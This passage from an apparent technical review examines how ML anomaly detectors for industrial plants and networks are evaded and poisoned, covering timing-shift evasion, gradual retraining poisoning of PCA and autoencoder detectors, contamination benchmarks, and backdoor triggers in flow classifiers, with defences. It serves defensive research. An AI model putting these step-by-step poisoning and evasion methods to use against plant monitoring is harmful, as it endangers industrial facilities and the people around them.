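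The phantom-state attack, which Ennaji and colleagues described in October 2026, requires even less of the attacker. It sends no queries to the detector, needs no recording of normal traffic, and changes only when packets leave. Many industrial detectors divide traffic into windows, two seconds long in this case, and compute a few statistics for each, such as the number of packets and the average gap between them. A packet due at 3.9 seconds belongs to the window from 2 to 4 seconds, but delaying it by 0.15 seconds moves it into the next window and changes the statistics for both. The attack moves only packets near a boundary, and never by more than the normal variation in that flow's timing.

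The effect varied widely across 14 categories of attack in two datasets. With shifts of up to one second, 85% to 96% of the previously detected windows escaped detection in one category, a slow form of denial of service that ties up connections. In four others, including ordinary denial of service and network scanning, no more than about 1.4% escaped. The shifts work only if the traffic spans several windows and has packets close to the window edges.

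The highest figures probably also overstate evasion. When the attack moves every packet out of a window, the detector has no record to judge, and Ennaji and colleagues count the window as an evasion. But those packets end up in a neighbouring window, where the detector may still flag them.

Larger timing shifts have more effect, but they are also easier to spot. In one category that Ennaji and colleagues examined closely, a check for drifting clocks missed 92% of the altered traffic when shifts were at most a tenth of a second, and 34% when they could reach one second.

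### Malware that only gains features

Malware is a cleaner test of whether an altered attack still works, because a program either runs or does not. Grosse and colleagues attacked neural networks that recognised malicious Android apps in DREBIN, a public collection. They used a variant of JSMA that could add up to 20 features to an app but could not remove any, a sensible restriction because deleting code may break the program. Zizzo and colleagues report that the altered samples fooled the classifiers 50% to 80% of the time, depending on the network, although the classifiers were more than 95% accurate before the attack.

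That attacker had full access to the model. Pierazzi and colleagues later built altered apps rather than just altered lists of features. Anthi and colleagues report that they automatically generated thousands of realistic apps that could evade a leading classifier, taking a few minutes per app on average. An attacker has more freedom with software than with a plant, because a program can contain plenty of material it never uses, and the water in a plant's tank has no equivalent.

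### Training on altered examples

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which adds altered attacks to the training data with their correct labels. In the original form that Zizzo and colleagues describe, the model's penalty during training is

penalty = ½ × (error on x) + ½ × (error on x + d)

where d is a quick one-step attack on the model as it stands. Later versions compute d with a stronger attack that takes many small steps, and the resulting models resist much better.

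Anthi and colleagues added a tenth of their altered records to the training set. The random forest then improved against every other JSMA setting they tried, while J48 improved significantly against only about 30% of them. The test was somewhat easy, because the altered training records came from the test data and the models later faced other versions of the same attacks. Anthi and colleagues also warn that nobody can anticipate every attack.

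In tests on SWaT, Mustafa and colleagues used JSMA to make 112,480 altered samples, added them to the normal data and trained three classifiers. The best model caught 34,060 of the 53,900 attack records, or 63%, with no false alarms. The paper reports that the classifiers "detected attacks with 95% accuracy", but accuracy here is the share of all records labelled correctly, and 88% of the test records were normal. One of the models, a random forest, never raised an alarm, so it missed every attack but still scored 88%.

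Even the 63% provides little evidence about new attacks, because Mustafa and colleagues made the training samples from the same attack recordings they used for the test. Their tables also don't show whether the altered samples could get past a detector. The study supports the narrower claim that a classifier trained on variations of known attacks can recognise some of the originals.

Ghosh and colleagues included two adversarially trained models in their benchmark, and the training helped only one of them against CorrShift. The decision tree's recall fell from 59% to 37% with adversarial training, and from 51% to zero without it. The recall of a simple probabilistic classifier fell from 85% to zero, as it did without adversarial training.

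The defence also has gaps that better training data would not close. Erba and colleagues point out that it does not apply to anomaly detectors, which have no "attack" class for the altered examples. That excludes many of the detectors best suited to industrial plants. Retraining may not stop a phantom-state attack either, because the fault is in how the software divides traffic into windows before the model processes it.

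### What the constraints cost an attacker

The attacks that respect at least some real limits make very different demands.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know | Queries to the live detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged valve and pump states (Zizzo and colleagues) | States reported to the detector | The detector and the process in full | None, given a perfect copy |
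| Generated readings (Erba and colleagues) | Some of the readings sent to the workstation | How normal traffic looks | None |
| CorrShift (Ghosh and colleagues) | Sensor readings | Which sensors move together | One per sensor for each batch |
| Delay and padding (Galli and colleagues) | One machine | The protocol | None |
| Phantom state (Ennaji and colleagues) | Timing of its own packets | Roughly how long the windows are | None |

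Constraints on the attacker protect against the crudest methods. Replay fails unless the attacker controls nearly every sensor, and many changes that seem effective in a table of features could never appear in real network traffic. Lack of feedback from the detector is one of the main obstacles that elShehaby and Matrawy describe, but generated readings, padding and delay all work without it. Without feedback, though, attacks are less reliable, because the same trick can defeat one detector but not another, and can fail entirely from a different machine. That may seriously deter an attacker with a single chance to damage a plant, but perhaps not one who doesn't mind being noticed.

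Access remains the larger obstacle for an attacker. The false readings that Erba and colleagues generated never reached the controllers. Readings forged at a remote sensor would reach them, so the attacker would have to find values that satisfy the detector and still let the damage proceed, which is a harder problem than most of these experiments posed. Authenticating sensor signals would make forgery on the network more difficult, as Erba and colleagues acknowledge. Authentication would not help if the attacker had taken over the historian or the detector's machine, and it would not stop a compromised device from sending its own packets late.

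## Can an attacker retrain a detector to accept an attack?

An attacker who wants to evade a detector has to find readings it already accepts. If the plant regularly retrains the detector on recent data, an attacker who controls some of that data can also try to change what the detector accepts.

Operators retrain detectors because pumps wear, sensors lose their calibration and raw materials vary. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, cite an experiment with two recordings of the same testbed made at different times. The process had changed so much between recordings that a detector trained on the older one was useless on the newer one until the researchers retrained it.

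### Slow poisoning of a traffic detector

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) gave an early demonstration of the danger, using a detector that monitors an internet provider's backbone for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data vary most.

A detector might watch two network links whose traffic rises and falls together. On a graph with one link on each axis, the measurements form a long, thin cloud, and the line along its length is the first principal component. The detector raises an alarm if a new point is too far from that line. If the line runs at 45 degrees to the first link's axis, a flood that adds 10 units of traffic to that link alone moves the point 10 × sin 45° ≈ 7.1 units away from the line. With an alarm distance of 6, the detector catches the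 flood.

Before the flood, the attacker adds harmless extra traffic, called chaff, to the first link. This stretches the cloud towards the planned flood and turns the line the same way. Once the angle has shrunk to 30 degrees, the same flood is only 10 × sin 30° = 5 units from the line, so the detector accepts it.

The detector in the study tracked traffic volumes on 54 links in Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 main sites, using data from 2004. It used principal component analysis (PCA) and treated four components as normal. The attacker could add traffic, called chaff, but could not delay or drop anyone else's traffic or falsify the routers' reports. Rubinstein and colleagues compared attackers with different knowledge. An uninformed attacker added chaff at random. A locally informed attacker could see the traffic on the link where the chaff entered, and added the most when that link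 was already busy, because this increases the variation that PCA measures. A globally informed attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which no real attacker could know.

On clean data, the detector missed 3.67% of the simulated floods. After one week of chaff that raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%, it missed 28% when the attacker was locally informed and 38% when the attacker was globally informed. When the locally informed attacker raised traffic by 20%, the detector did little better than random guessing. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues had already found in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008) that giving the detector more principal components does not help.

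The slow version, which Rubinstein and colleagues named the Boiling Frog attack, exploits weekly retraining. The attacker adds a little chaff in the first week and more each week after. Before each retraining, the operators discard whatever the current detector has flagged, but that detector has already learned from the previous week's chaff. When the attacker raised traffic by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. To make the detector miss half of the floods within a single week, the attacker had to raise traffic by about 18%.

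Discarding the flagged data gave little protection. On the slower schedules, it removed only about 5% of the chaff. On the 15% schedule, it removed much more at first, but after a month the detector had learned from enough chaff that the share removed also fell to about 5%.

### A detector that ignores outliers

The defence, also called ANTIDOTE, changes how the detector measures variation. Ordinary PCA finds the directions with the greatest variance, which a few extreme values can greatly increase. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median.

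Five traffic readings of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of 1.6 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker pushes the last reading up to 40, the standard deviation rises to 13.7, while the median absolute deviation stays at 1. The ANTIDOTE defence multiplies the median absolute deviation by a constant, which makes no difference here. It also centres the data on a median and sets the alarm threshold with a distribution that allows for occasional large errors.

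In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) reports that ordinary PCA and ANTIDOTE perform about equally well on clean data. With 10% chaff from the locally informed attacker, ordinary PCA performs much worse and ANTIDOTE only slightly worse.

Odd values barely affect a median as long as they are in the minority. A median therefore suits a backbone network, where the attacker's junk traffic mixes with plenty of honest traffic. In an industrial plant, an attacker who has taken over a sensor can falsify every reading it sends, so the median shifts with them.

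### From 50 to 60 in small steps

Suppose a detector watches one reading whose normal value is 50, and sounds an alarm if a reading is more than 2 units from normal. The attacker wants it to accept 60. Reporting 60 straight away would set off the alarm, so the attacker reports 51.5. The detector accepts this, and the next retraining moves normal to 51.5. The attacker then reports 53, and continues in steps of 1.5. The detector will accept 60 once normal has reached 58, which takes six retrainings:

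50 + 6 × 1.5 = 59

If each retraining moves the model only half way towards the new data, normal rises by 0.75 at a time and the attacker needs eleven:

50 + 11 × 0.75 = 58.25

With weekly retraining, the cautious model gains the defender five weeks. The alarm limits the size of each step but not the total distance.

Retraining can also make the detector reject true readings. In the faster case of the example, normal is 53 after two retrainings, so a true reading of 50 sets off the alarm. The attacker would then have to falsify every reading, and missing one would expose the attack. A detector that accepted both 50 and 60 would be more useful to the attacker. A model with a single normal value and a fixed tolerance can't do that, but an autoencoder might, since it can learn to rebuild more than one pattern.

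### Computing the poison for an autoencoder

Kravchik and Shabtai tested this on water-plant data. In their papers, the attacker controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector, including its weights, alarm threshold and retraining schedule. In the later papers, they justify assuming full knowledge on the ground that states often sponsor attacks on industrial systems. An attacker who did not know the schedule could space the batches of false data further apart, so that the detector is retrained at least once between batches.

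In mathematical terms, the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. Let P be the false data and w the weights that the detector learns from its usual training data together with P. The attacker looks for the P that makes the detector's error on the planned attack as small as possible, under two conditions:

- nothing in P raises an alarm
- the retrained detector raises no alarm on clean data

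The attacker controls the poisoned data P but not the detector's weights w, and how P changes w depends on the whole course of training. Kravchik and Shabtai proposed two methods for finding P.

*Interpolation* needs no calculus. It starts from a normal stretch of readings and the readings planned for the attack.

1. Make a candidate half way between the two.
2. If the candidate raises an alarm, go back and take a smaller step.
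3. If it raises no alarm, add it to the training data, retrain the detector, and take the next, larger step from there.
4. Stop when the retrained detector accepts the planned attack, or when the steps have become too small to make progress.

With a normal value of 50 and a target of 60, the first candidate is 55, which sets off the alarm. If the method halves its step after each failure, it tries 52.5, which also fails, and then 51.25, which passes.

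*Back-gradient poisoning* calculates which change to the false data would help most. By the chain rule of calculus,

effect of P on the attack's error = (effect of P on w) × (effect of w on the attack's error)

The second factor is easy to compute, but the first is hard because training changes the weights many times without storing the intermediate values. The method therefore runs the training backwards, undoing one update at a time and adding up the influence of the false data on each. It then moves the false data a small step in the direction that most reduces the error on the planned attack. If the result raises an alarm, the method returns to the last version that passed and tries a shorter step.

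With either method, too much poisoned data may make the detector raise alarms on clean data. The attacker can fix this by adding clean data until those alarms stop. Because one false reading falls into several overlapping windows, each poison sample must be a long stretch of readings covering at least one full cycle of the process.

### February 2020: the detector resists

*Can't Boil This Frog*, the first paper in the series, is named after the earlier attack but reports the opposite result. Kravchik and Shabtai tried both methods on ten of the recorded SWaT attacks, all of which falsified a sensor reading. In most of them, the false value was far outside the range of the training data. In one, the reported tank level reached 1.81 on a scale where 1 was the highest level in that data.

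Neither method could make the detector accept any of the ten attacks at full size. When the researchers scaled the attacks down, the detector accepted four of them, at between 34% and 70% of their recorded size. One of the four needed no poison because scaling it down had already put it below the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold stopped that attack, and adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three.

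Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors based on physical processes "cannot easily be manipulated". They suggested that the strong links between physical readings leave little room for a false pattern, and that a small network may lack the spare capacity to learn one without spoiling its predictions on clean data.

### December 2020: the detector gives way

In March 2021, Kravchik and Shabtai presented a conference paper with a third researcher, Battista Biggio, that reached a different conclusion. They tested seven of the original ten attacks, all of which falsified the level of a tank. They ran each attack against detectors that read windows of 2, 10, 20 or 30 time steps, which made 28 cases for each poisoning method. Interpolation succeeded in 25 cases and back-gradient poisoning in 20. The successful cases took between 1 and 39 poison samples.

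In February, poisoning failed completely for three of the seven attacks, even when the attacks were reduced in size. In December, interpolation made the detector accept all three at every window length.

The methods were the same in both papers, so the reason for the change must lie in the tests.

| | February 2020 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, as recorded | Seven, simulated on normal recordings |
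| True readings during the attack | Unknown | Known |
| Size of the falsification | Often far beyond the normal range, then scaled down | A shift no larger than the width of the normal range |
| Signals in the model | Two, or four in follow-up tests | Three or four |
| Training stopped when the error fell to | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The SWaT recordings contain the false values that the attackers sent but not the true levels behind them. In February the researchers therefore had no true reading from which to start the poisoning, and had to work backwards from the attack to the nearest readings that raised no alarm. In December they applied the same kind of falsification to stretches of normal data, so they knew both the true and the false values. This is closer to the situation both papers describe, since an attacker who controls a sensor can see its true readings.

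The size of the false level probably mattered too. A detector trained only on levels up to 1 would have to change a lot before it accepted 1.81. A real attacker could choose a false level closer to the normal range, if that still did the damage.

The December results particularly weaken the first paper's evidence on extra sensors. In February, modelling four particular signals from the first tank blocked the poisoning of two attacks. The December model used the same four signals for the same two attacks, but interpolation succeeded against it at every window length, so those signals don't make a detector resistant in general. Because so many details of the test changed together, the two papers can't show how much each change contributed to the different result.

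The December result has limits. Each model covered only three or four of SWaT's 51 sensors and actuators, and many real detectors monitor far more. The attacker had perfect knowledge. The poison often had to be longer than the original training data, which would give operators time to notice something odd. The experiments used only recorded data, so they did not show how the plant would have responded to the false readings.

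### 2022: a plant that reacts

A false liquid level reading can make a controller open a valve, which changes other readings, and those changes may reveal the poisoning. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) tests this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. Twenty controllers keep the simulated plant stable, and the plant shuts itself down if a pressure, temperature or liquid level leaves its safe range.

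The attacker aimed to falsify one sensor and cause a shutdown in a different part of the plant after the falsification had ended. In one attack, the falsified sensor overstated the flow of liquid out of a tank called the separator, so the controller partly closed a valve and liquid built up behind it. When the sensor reported the true flow again, the controller opened the valve. The liquid rushed into the next vessel, which overfilled and triggered the shutdown.

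The plant's reactions made poisoning much harder to plan. The controllers corrected small falsifications, and large ones shut the plant down too early. The same attack could succeed or fail depending on when it began. Poisoning could also destabilize the process and shut the plant down before the attacker was ready.

The researchers trained two extra models. The first predicted how the other readings would respond to the poison, so the attacker could check in advance whether the detector would notice. The second estimated the chance of a shutdown. The attacker injected poison only when that chance was below about 40%, and launched the attack only when it was above 80%.

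With this help, interpolation succeeded for all four attacks, using 4 to 11 poison samples. Three of the attacks then raised no alerts. The fourth raised 71, down from 349 without poisoning, all after the falsification had ended and just before the shutdown. Back-gradient poisoning was too erratic on this plant for the researchers to use it in the simulator.

The simulation addresses one of the main objections to the December paper, because the poison worked even though the process was reacting against it. But the attack takes a lot of preparation. The attacker needed an exact copy of the detector and a simulator of the plant, since an intruder can't repeatedly practise shutdowns on the real one. The researchers used between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases for each attack to build the model that predicted shutdowns.

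### When the attacker has the wrong detector

Kravchik and colleagues also used artificial signals to test poisoning when the attacker lacks perfect knowledge. First they changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Back-gradient poison succeeded against the original optimiser in 32 combinations of settings. It still worked in 13 of these after a switch to a second optimiser, and in 9 with a third.

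When only the window length differed, poison made for short windows usually worked against detectors with longer windows, but the reverse rarely held. These tests favored the attacker, because all the poison entered the training data at once and the detector could not reject any of it.

The researchers also tested poison computed for an autoencoder on a different kind of network, a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns that recur over time. The poison failed in all 70 combinations. It did reduce the convolutional network's error on the attack by a similar amount, but not enough to hide the attack, so a more persistent attacker might do better. Evasion seems to transfer more easily. In most of Ghosh and colleagues' tests, readings altered to fool one detector also fooled another.

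### Slowing the poison down

Both of the later papers recommend a stricter alarm threshold, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps. On the SWaT data, the threshold could fall to 0.05 without causing false alarms. The poisoning succeeded against detectors set at 0.1 or 0.2, which were looser than necessary. For at least one of the attacks, poisoning became impossible once the threshold was low enough.

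Longer windows also help, because the false readings have to fit a longer history. They reduce accuracy only slightly. The detector's F1 score over all the SWaT attacks was 0.846 with single readings and 0.828 with windows of 30. But the tests with mismatched windows suggest that an attacker who prepares for a short window may still get past a longer one.

A third defence runs two detectors, one with a short window and one with a long window, and raises an alarm if either detects a problem. In a test on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poison samples to defeat the short-window detector alone, 5 to defeat the long-window detector alone and 62 to defeat the pair. Because the attack on the convolutional network failed, combining two different kinds of detector might work better, but the researchers did not test this.

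These measures mostly delay an attacker. Kravchik and colleagues found that, with unlimited time, their methods could make the autoencoder accept almost any attack. The exception was attacks with readings well outside the range of values that the network's last layer can produce. That range is fixed, so retraining cannot teach the detector to reconstruct those readings. It works much like a hand-written limit, and the wider it is, the less it protects.

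### Poisoning or genuine drift?

A stricter threshold that blocks the attacker also keeps the detector from adapting to some of the changes that the plant introduced retraining to handle. Suppose the detector in the earlier example tolerates only 1 unit instead of 2. If a worn pump shifts the true reading by 1.2 between retrainings, the new readings will set off the alarm. Because the plant retrains only on data that raised no alarm, the detector will never be trained on them.

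Rubinstein and colleagues say that a learner can't distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. Over the six months of Abilene data they used, traffic changed so much that PCA did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. They therefore ran the Boiling Frog test on simulated weeks with no long-term drift. The detector failed even though this made its task easier, but the test can't show how well the attack would have worked among real changes in traffic.

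Drift can also hinder the attacker. Kravchik and colleagues expect a long poisoning campaign to fail in practice, because natural changes in the process will make the earlier poison ineffective. elShehaby and Matrawy similarly argue that retraining spoils a prepared evasion. How quickly the poison loses its effect is unknown. In the plant simulation, the researchers trained the detector on the poison and then tested the attack, without any clean retraining in between. The PCA detector learned afresh each week from the previous week's data, so a week without chaff should have largely restored it. A model that keeps its old weights, or mixes old data with new, could take longer to recover.

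*Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a dissertation from Purdue University, treats poisoning as a kind of drift, in which harmless-looking samples shift the detector until it accepts the real attack. It estimates the smallest number of samples an attacker would need against three standard anomaly detection methods, and checks these estimates against the numbers needed on public test data. A plant could compare such an estimate with the amount of unchecked data that enters each retraining.

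Keeping an old copy of the detector would make slow changes easier to see. In the example that began at 50, every false reading is within 2 units of the current model, but the second, 53, is 3 units from the original. The old copy would raise an alarm at that point, with five of the six retrainings still to come. It would also raise an alarm if the process had really moved to 53.

Physically inconsistent readings can also be a sign of an attack. When a pump wears out, flow, pressure and tank levels all change in consistent ways. An attacker who controls one sensor can falsify only one of those readings, and a small daily mismatch between a tank's level and the water flowing in and out will add up over weeks. A badly calibrated sensor produces the same mismatch, though, so the mismatch can't prove an attack. Someone has to check the level with an independent instrument before the new readings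 enter the training data.

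## How much bad data in a training set is enough?

Some plants train a detector once, on archived data, instead of retraining it while the process runs. An attacker cannot shift such a detector gradually, but one batch of bad records in the archive affects every decision until somebody replaces the detector. The size of the batch needed depends on its purpose. In experiments, corrupting 1% of the training data was enough to ruin some detectors for general use, while planting a hidden rule that works only for the attacker took far less.

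### Eleven detectors and one archive

In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues tested how contamination affects 11 anomaly detectors trained on SWaT data. They spoiled the training data in three ways:

- *Random injection* adds randomly chosen attack records to the normal ones.
- *Similarity-targeted injection* adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- *Feature noise* adds nothing, but slightly alters some of the normal records. If a sensor's readings typically vary by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical alteration is 0.03.

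The injected records equaled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. Most of the detectors used a pool of about 276,700 normal records, so 1% is about 2,767 records, or 46 minutes of readings taken once a second, and 10% is nearly eight hours.

The researchers kept the validation and test data clean, so they used correct labels to set the alarm thresholds even for the contaminated models. A plant that also had labelling errors in its validation data would probably do worse.

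The table gives each detector's score on clean data and its largest loss under any of the twelve combinations of method and amount.

| Detector | What makes a record suspicious | Clean F1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 30 consecutive readings are hard to rebuild | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Its surroundings are emptier than those of its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
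| Angle-based detector | Its 10 nearest neighbours all lie in similar directions | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | A single reading of all sensors is hard to rebuild | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | The fifth-nearest training record is far away | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | It lies outside a boundary drawn around the training data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | It lies far from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
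| Histogram | Its sensor values are individually rare | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based | It lies far from any large cluster | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | A few random splits separate it from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | It lies far from the centre of the most typical data | 0.726 | 0.126 |

Random injection lowered detection scores the most. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the F1 score of the LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that reads sequences, fell from 0.881 to about 0.440. Local outlier factor also fell, from 0.876 to about 0.398, as did nearest neighbours, from 0.848 to 0.335, and the angle-based detector, from 0.874 to 0.305. The ordinary autoencoder declined gradually and still scored 0.566 at 10%.

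At their worst, the three detectors that rely on neighbours scored between 0.20 and 0.22, no better than the 0.22 that calling every record an attack would have scored on the same data. An engineer who chose the detector with the best score on clean data would have picked one that failed at 1%.

Similarity-targeted injection often did less damage at low amounts, although the neighbour-based detectors also failed by the time it reached 10%. Feature noise had little effect, but Ozbek and colleagues tested only one noise level, and it was small. They did not test a sensor that reads consistently too high, which is a different kind of error.

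### Neighbours and averages

So few records do so much harm because the nearest-neighbour rule depends on the distance to only the fifth-nearest training record. A ten-minute attack on SWaT produces 600 records, many of them almost identical. The benchmark's random split would put about 420 of them in the training set, and 1% random injection would relabel about 30 of those as normal. The researchers trained this detector on a sample of 50,000 records to save computing time. If they drew the sample after the injection, about five of the 30 would remain, which is just enough near-copies to make the rest of that attack look familiar.

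Local outlier factor compares how crowded the area around a record is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are. An attack record normally stands out because its neighbours are in dense, normal regions. If some of those neighbours are injected attack records, which are just as isolated, the difference shrinks. The angle-based rule treats a record as an outlier if all its neighbours lie on one side of it, so injected copies can hide a record by surrounding it.

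The steadier detectors summarise the whole training set, so a small minority of records has little influence. Suppose normal readings vary along a line with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the attack records all lie 0.5 to the same side of it. The variance along the line is 0.3² = 0.09. If one record in a hundred is an attack, the variance across the line is about 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. PCA keeps the line as its main direction and discards the direction across it, so a record 0.5 away from the line still raises an alarm.

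The other stable methods limit the effect of bad records in different ways. Each tree in the isolation forest uses 256 records, so only two or three would be injected ones if 1% of the training data were bad. The histogram method counts values in ten bins per sensor, and one extra record per hundred barely changes the counts in well-filled bins. The SVM's settings let it leave up to about 1% of its training records outside the boundary.

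The isolation forest and PCA were more stable, but on clean data they missed 42% and 31% of attack records, while local outlier factor missed 14%. Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and the SVM as a compromise, partly because they train quickly. PCA trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 264 for nearest neighbours.

### Why 1% is not a threshold

The random split may exaggerate the damage. Two readings taken a second apart can end up on opposite sides of the split, so the benchmark partly measures whether a detector accepts an attack after training on near-copies of it labelled as normal. For the LSTM autoencoder, the injected records may include some from its own test period. The injected records also came from scattered moments, so the windows of 30 that contained them combined readings that were not consecutive in the plant.

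If an engineer exported 46 minutes too many by mistake, the extra records would probably come from one or two attacks, whereas random injection spread the same number over all the attacks in the recording. A neighbour-based detector trained on the engineer's data might therefore miss one kind of sabotage but still detect the rest.

A deliberate attacker, however, could need far less than 1%. Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three methods optimises the bad records against the model. An attacker who wants the nearest-neighbour detector to accept one particular state needs only five copies of it among the 50,000 training records, or 0.01%. PCA's good result doesn't guarantee that it would resist a deliberate attacker either, since carefully placed chaff defeated it in the ANTIDOTE experiments.

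### Backdoors

Contamination lowers a detector's score, so a test on clean, labelled data can expose the problem. But an attacker who plants a backdoor wants the detector to pass that test.

Suppose a detector learns from a million network connections, and a hundred of them, all labelled normal, contain a pause of an unusual length that occurs nowhere else. The model can reduce its training error by learning that this pause means "normal", and no other record contradicts the rule. The attacker later adds the same pause to a real attack so that the detector will classify it as normal. A backdoor can need so little data because its trigger is rare, so its effect is hardly diluted by ordinary records, unlike that of injected attack records.

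An early study of malware classifiers, *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), used much more poisoned data. The researchers tested their attack on EMBER, a public collection of data on Windows programs. They assumed that the attacker could submit harmless files to a shared collection but could not control the labels, which came from antivirus engines. The attacker marked 6,000 harmless files, 1% of the training set, with a pattern of eight feature values. The trained classifier then caught less than 3% of the malware that carried the same pattern, although it had recognised all of those samples before the attack. Its accuracy on unmarked files hardly changed.

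That attacker could set any feature to any value that already occurred in harmless files. Severi and colleagues then restricted the pattern to 17 features that a tool could change in real programs, and the classifier still caught 56% of the marked malware. They ran a sample of the malware to which they had successfully added the pattern, and about two thirds of the files still worked.

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (October 2026), Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues at the defence company Thales reported that an attack succeeded with a much smaller share of the data poisoned. They trained a neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of network flows. Each flow summarises one connection using more than 80 features, such as its duration and the gaps between packets. The attacker manipulated the values of one or two features as a trigger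 to get malicious flows classified as harmless.

Timing features made the best triggers. Their average success rate across four types of attack was close to 100% at very low poisoning rates, while packet rates usually needed more poisoned data. With a two-feature trigger, accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor.

The headline figure is 0.001% of the training data. The dataset contains more than 16 million flows, according to *ST-GAT* (2026), a paper on another network detector. Spelter and colleagues trained on 80% of their data, so 0.001% would be roughly 130 flows. This was not always enough in their detailed results for password-guessing attacks. The last column gives the success rate after a repair described below.

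| Share poisoned | Approximate number of flows | Trigger succeeds | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 130 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 260 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 640 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 1,300 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 6,400 | 100% | 1% |

Even 640 flows are a tiny share of nearly 13 million, and no engineer would find them by reading through the data. But the experiment changed features in a dataset rather than sending packets across a network. An attacker can lengthen the gaps between their own packets, so timing triggers are plausible, but the target's replies also affect some of these features. The result comes from one dataset and one type of model.

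The percentages in different studies are therefore hard to compare. Severi's malware attacker had no control over labels, which makes the task harder. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) kept that restriction for network traffic and still found triggers that worked at very low poisoning rates. By contrast, *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes successful backdoors with 10% to 40% of the data poisoned. Those tests show that fault detectors can learn a backdoor, but they don't show the minimum amount of poisoned data needed.

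### Searching for an unknown trigger

A defender who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know which features to check. Spelter and colleagues search for the trigger by changing one feature at a time in flows that the model does not classify as harmless. They add a constant to the feature, overwrite it with a fixed value, or copy in values from harmless traffic. For each feature, they record the smallest change that makes the model classify a large share of these flows, for example 80%, as harmless.

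This search is not enough by itself, because clean models are also sensitive to some features. In one test, the packet rate was the poisoned feature, but 20 untouched features ranked above it. The researchers therefore train a second model of the same design on a small set of trusted data and run the same search on it. A feature is suspicious if the two models react to it differently.

Let a be the difference between the two models in the smallest change needed, and b the difference in the highest success rate. The method divides each by the largest value found for any feature, so both range from 0 to 1, and then computes

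score = (a + b + √(a² + b²)) / 3

When the researchers poisoned flow duration, that feature had the largest difference in the change needed, so a = 1. Its difference in success rate was 0.1625, and the largest for any feature was 0.185, so b = 0.1625 / 0.185 = 0.88. Its score was (1 + 0.88 + 1.33) / 3 = 1.07. The next feature scored 0.67, so the search clearly identified the poisoned one.

The poisoned packet rate also moved from 21st place to first. But when the trigger was the total time between packets in one direction, it scored 0.889 and came second to an untouched feature with 0.914, so an analyst would have investigated the wrong feature first. The search also changes only one feature at a time, although some of the strongest triggers in the study combined two.

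The repair in the table above removes the neurons that react most strongly to the trigger and then briefly retrains the network on clean data. It nearly eliminated the backdoor in four of the five cases. In the fifth, where 0.005% of the data was poisoned, the trigger still worked about a quarter of the time.

Norwegian defence researchers Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) look inside the model instead. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, they calculate how much each feature contributed to each decision, then group flows with similar contributions. They planted a trigger in 1% of a network dataset by setting one packet field to a value that never occurred in clean traffic. The grouping put more than 3,200 flows with that value in a separate cluster. Cutting the links in the model that mainly served this cluster raised detection of malicious flows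 with the trigger from 5% to 91%, about the same as for those without it, and required no retraining.

This method needs data that contain the trigger, which a company that downloads a finished model may not have. It also can't distinguish a planted rule from an accidental one, since a model may rely too heavily on a single feature because its training data were unrepresentative. An analyst has to decide whether the reliance makes sense. Høyheim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that nobody can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors.

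### Filtering the training data

Removing bad records before training would avoid having to repair the model. One way to find them is to watch how a neural network learns. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder for only ten rounds, measuring after each one how closely it rebuilds every record. They expect the results to settle steadily for normal records and fluctuate for anomalies.

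Suppose the similarity between a normal record and its rebuilt version goes from 0.90 to 0.92 and then to 0.93. The changes are 0.02 and 0.01, and their standard deviation is 0.005. For an attack record, the similarity might go from 0.60 to 0.85 and then down to 0.70. Those changes are 0.25 and −0.15, and their standard deviation is 0.20. The method then uses an isolation forest to find records with unusual scores and deletes them. The defender does not need to know how much of the data is bad.

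The detectors most affected by contamination improved most after the cleaning. On one network dataset, the average F1 score of local outlier factor rose from 0.33 to 0.80, while the autoencoder's rose from 0.60 to 0.70. The cleaning method worked poorly when more than about 23% of the records were bad, because the anomalies were no longer rare.

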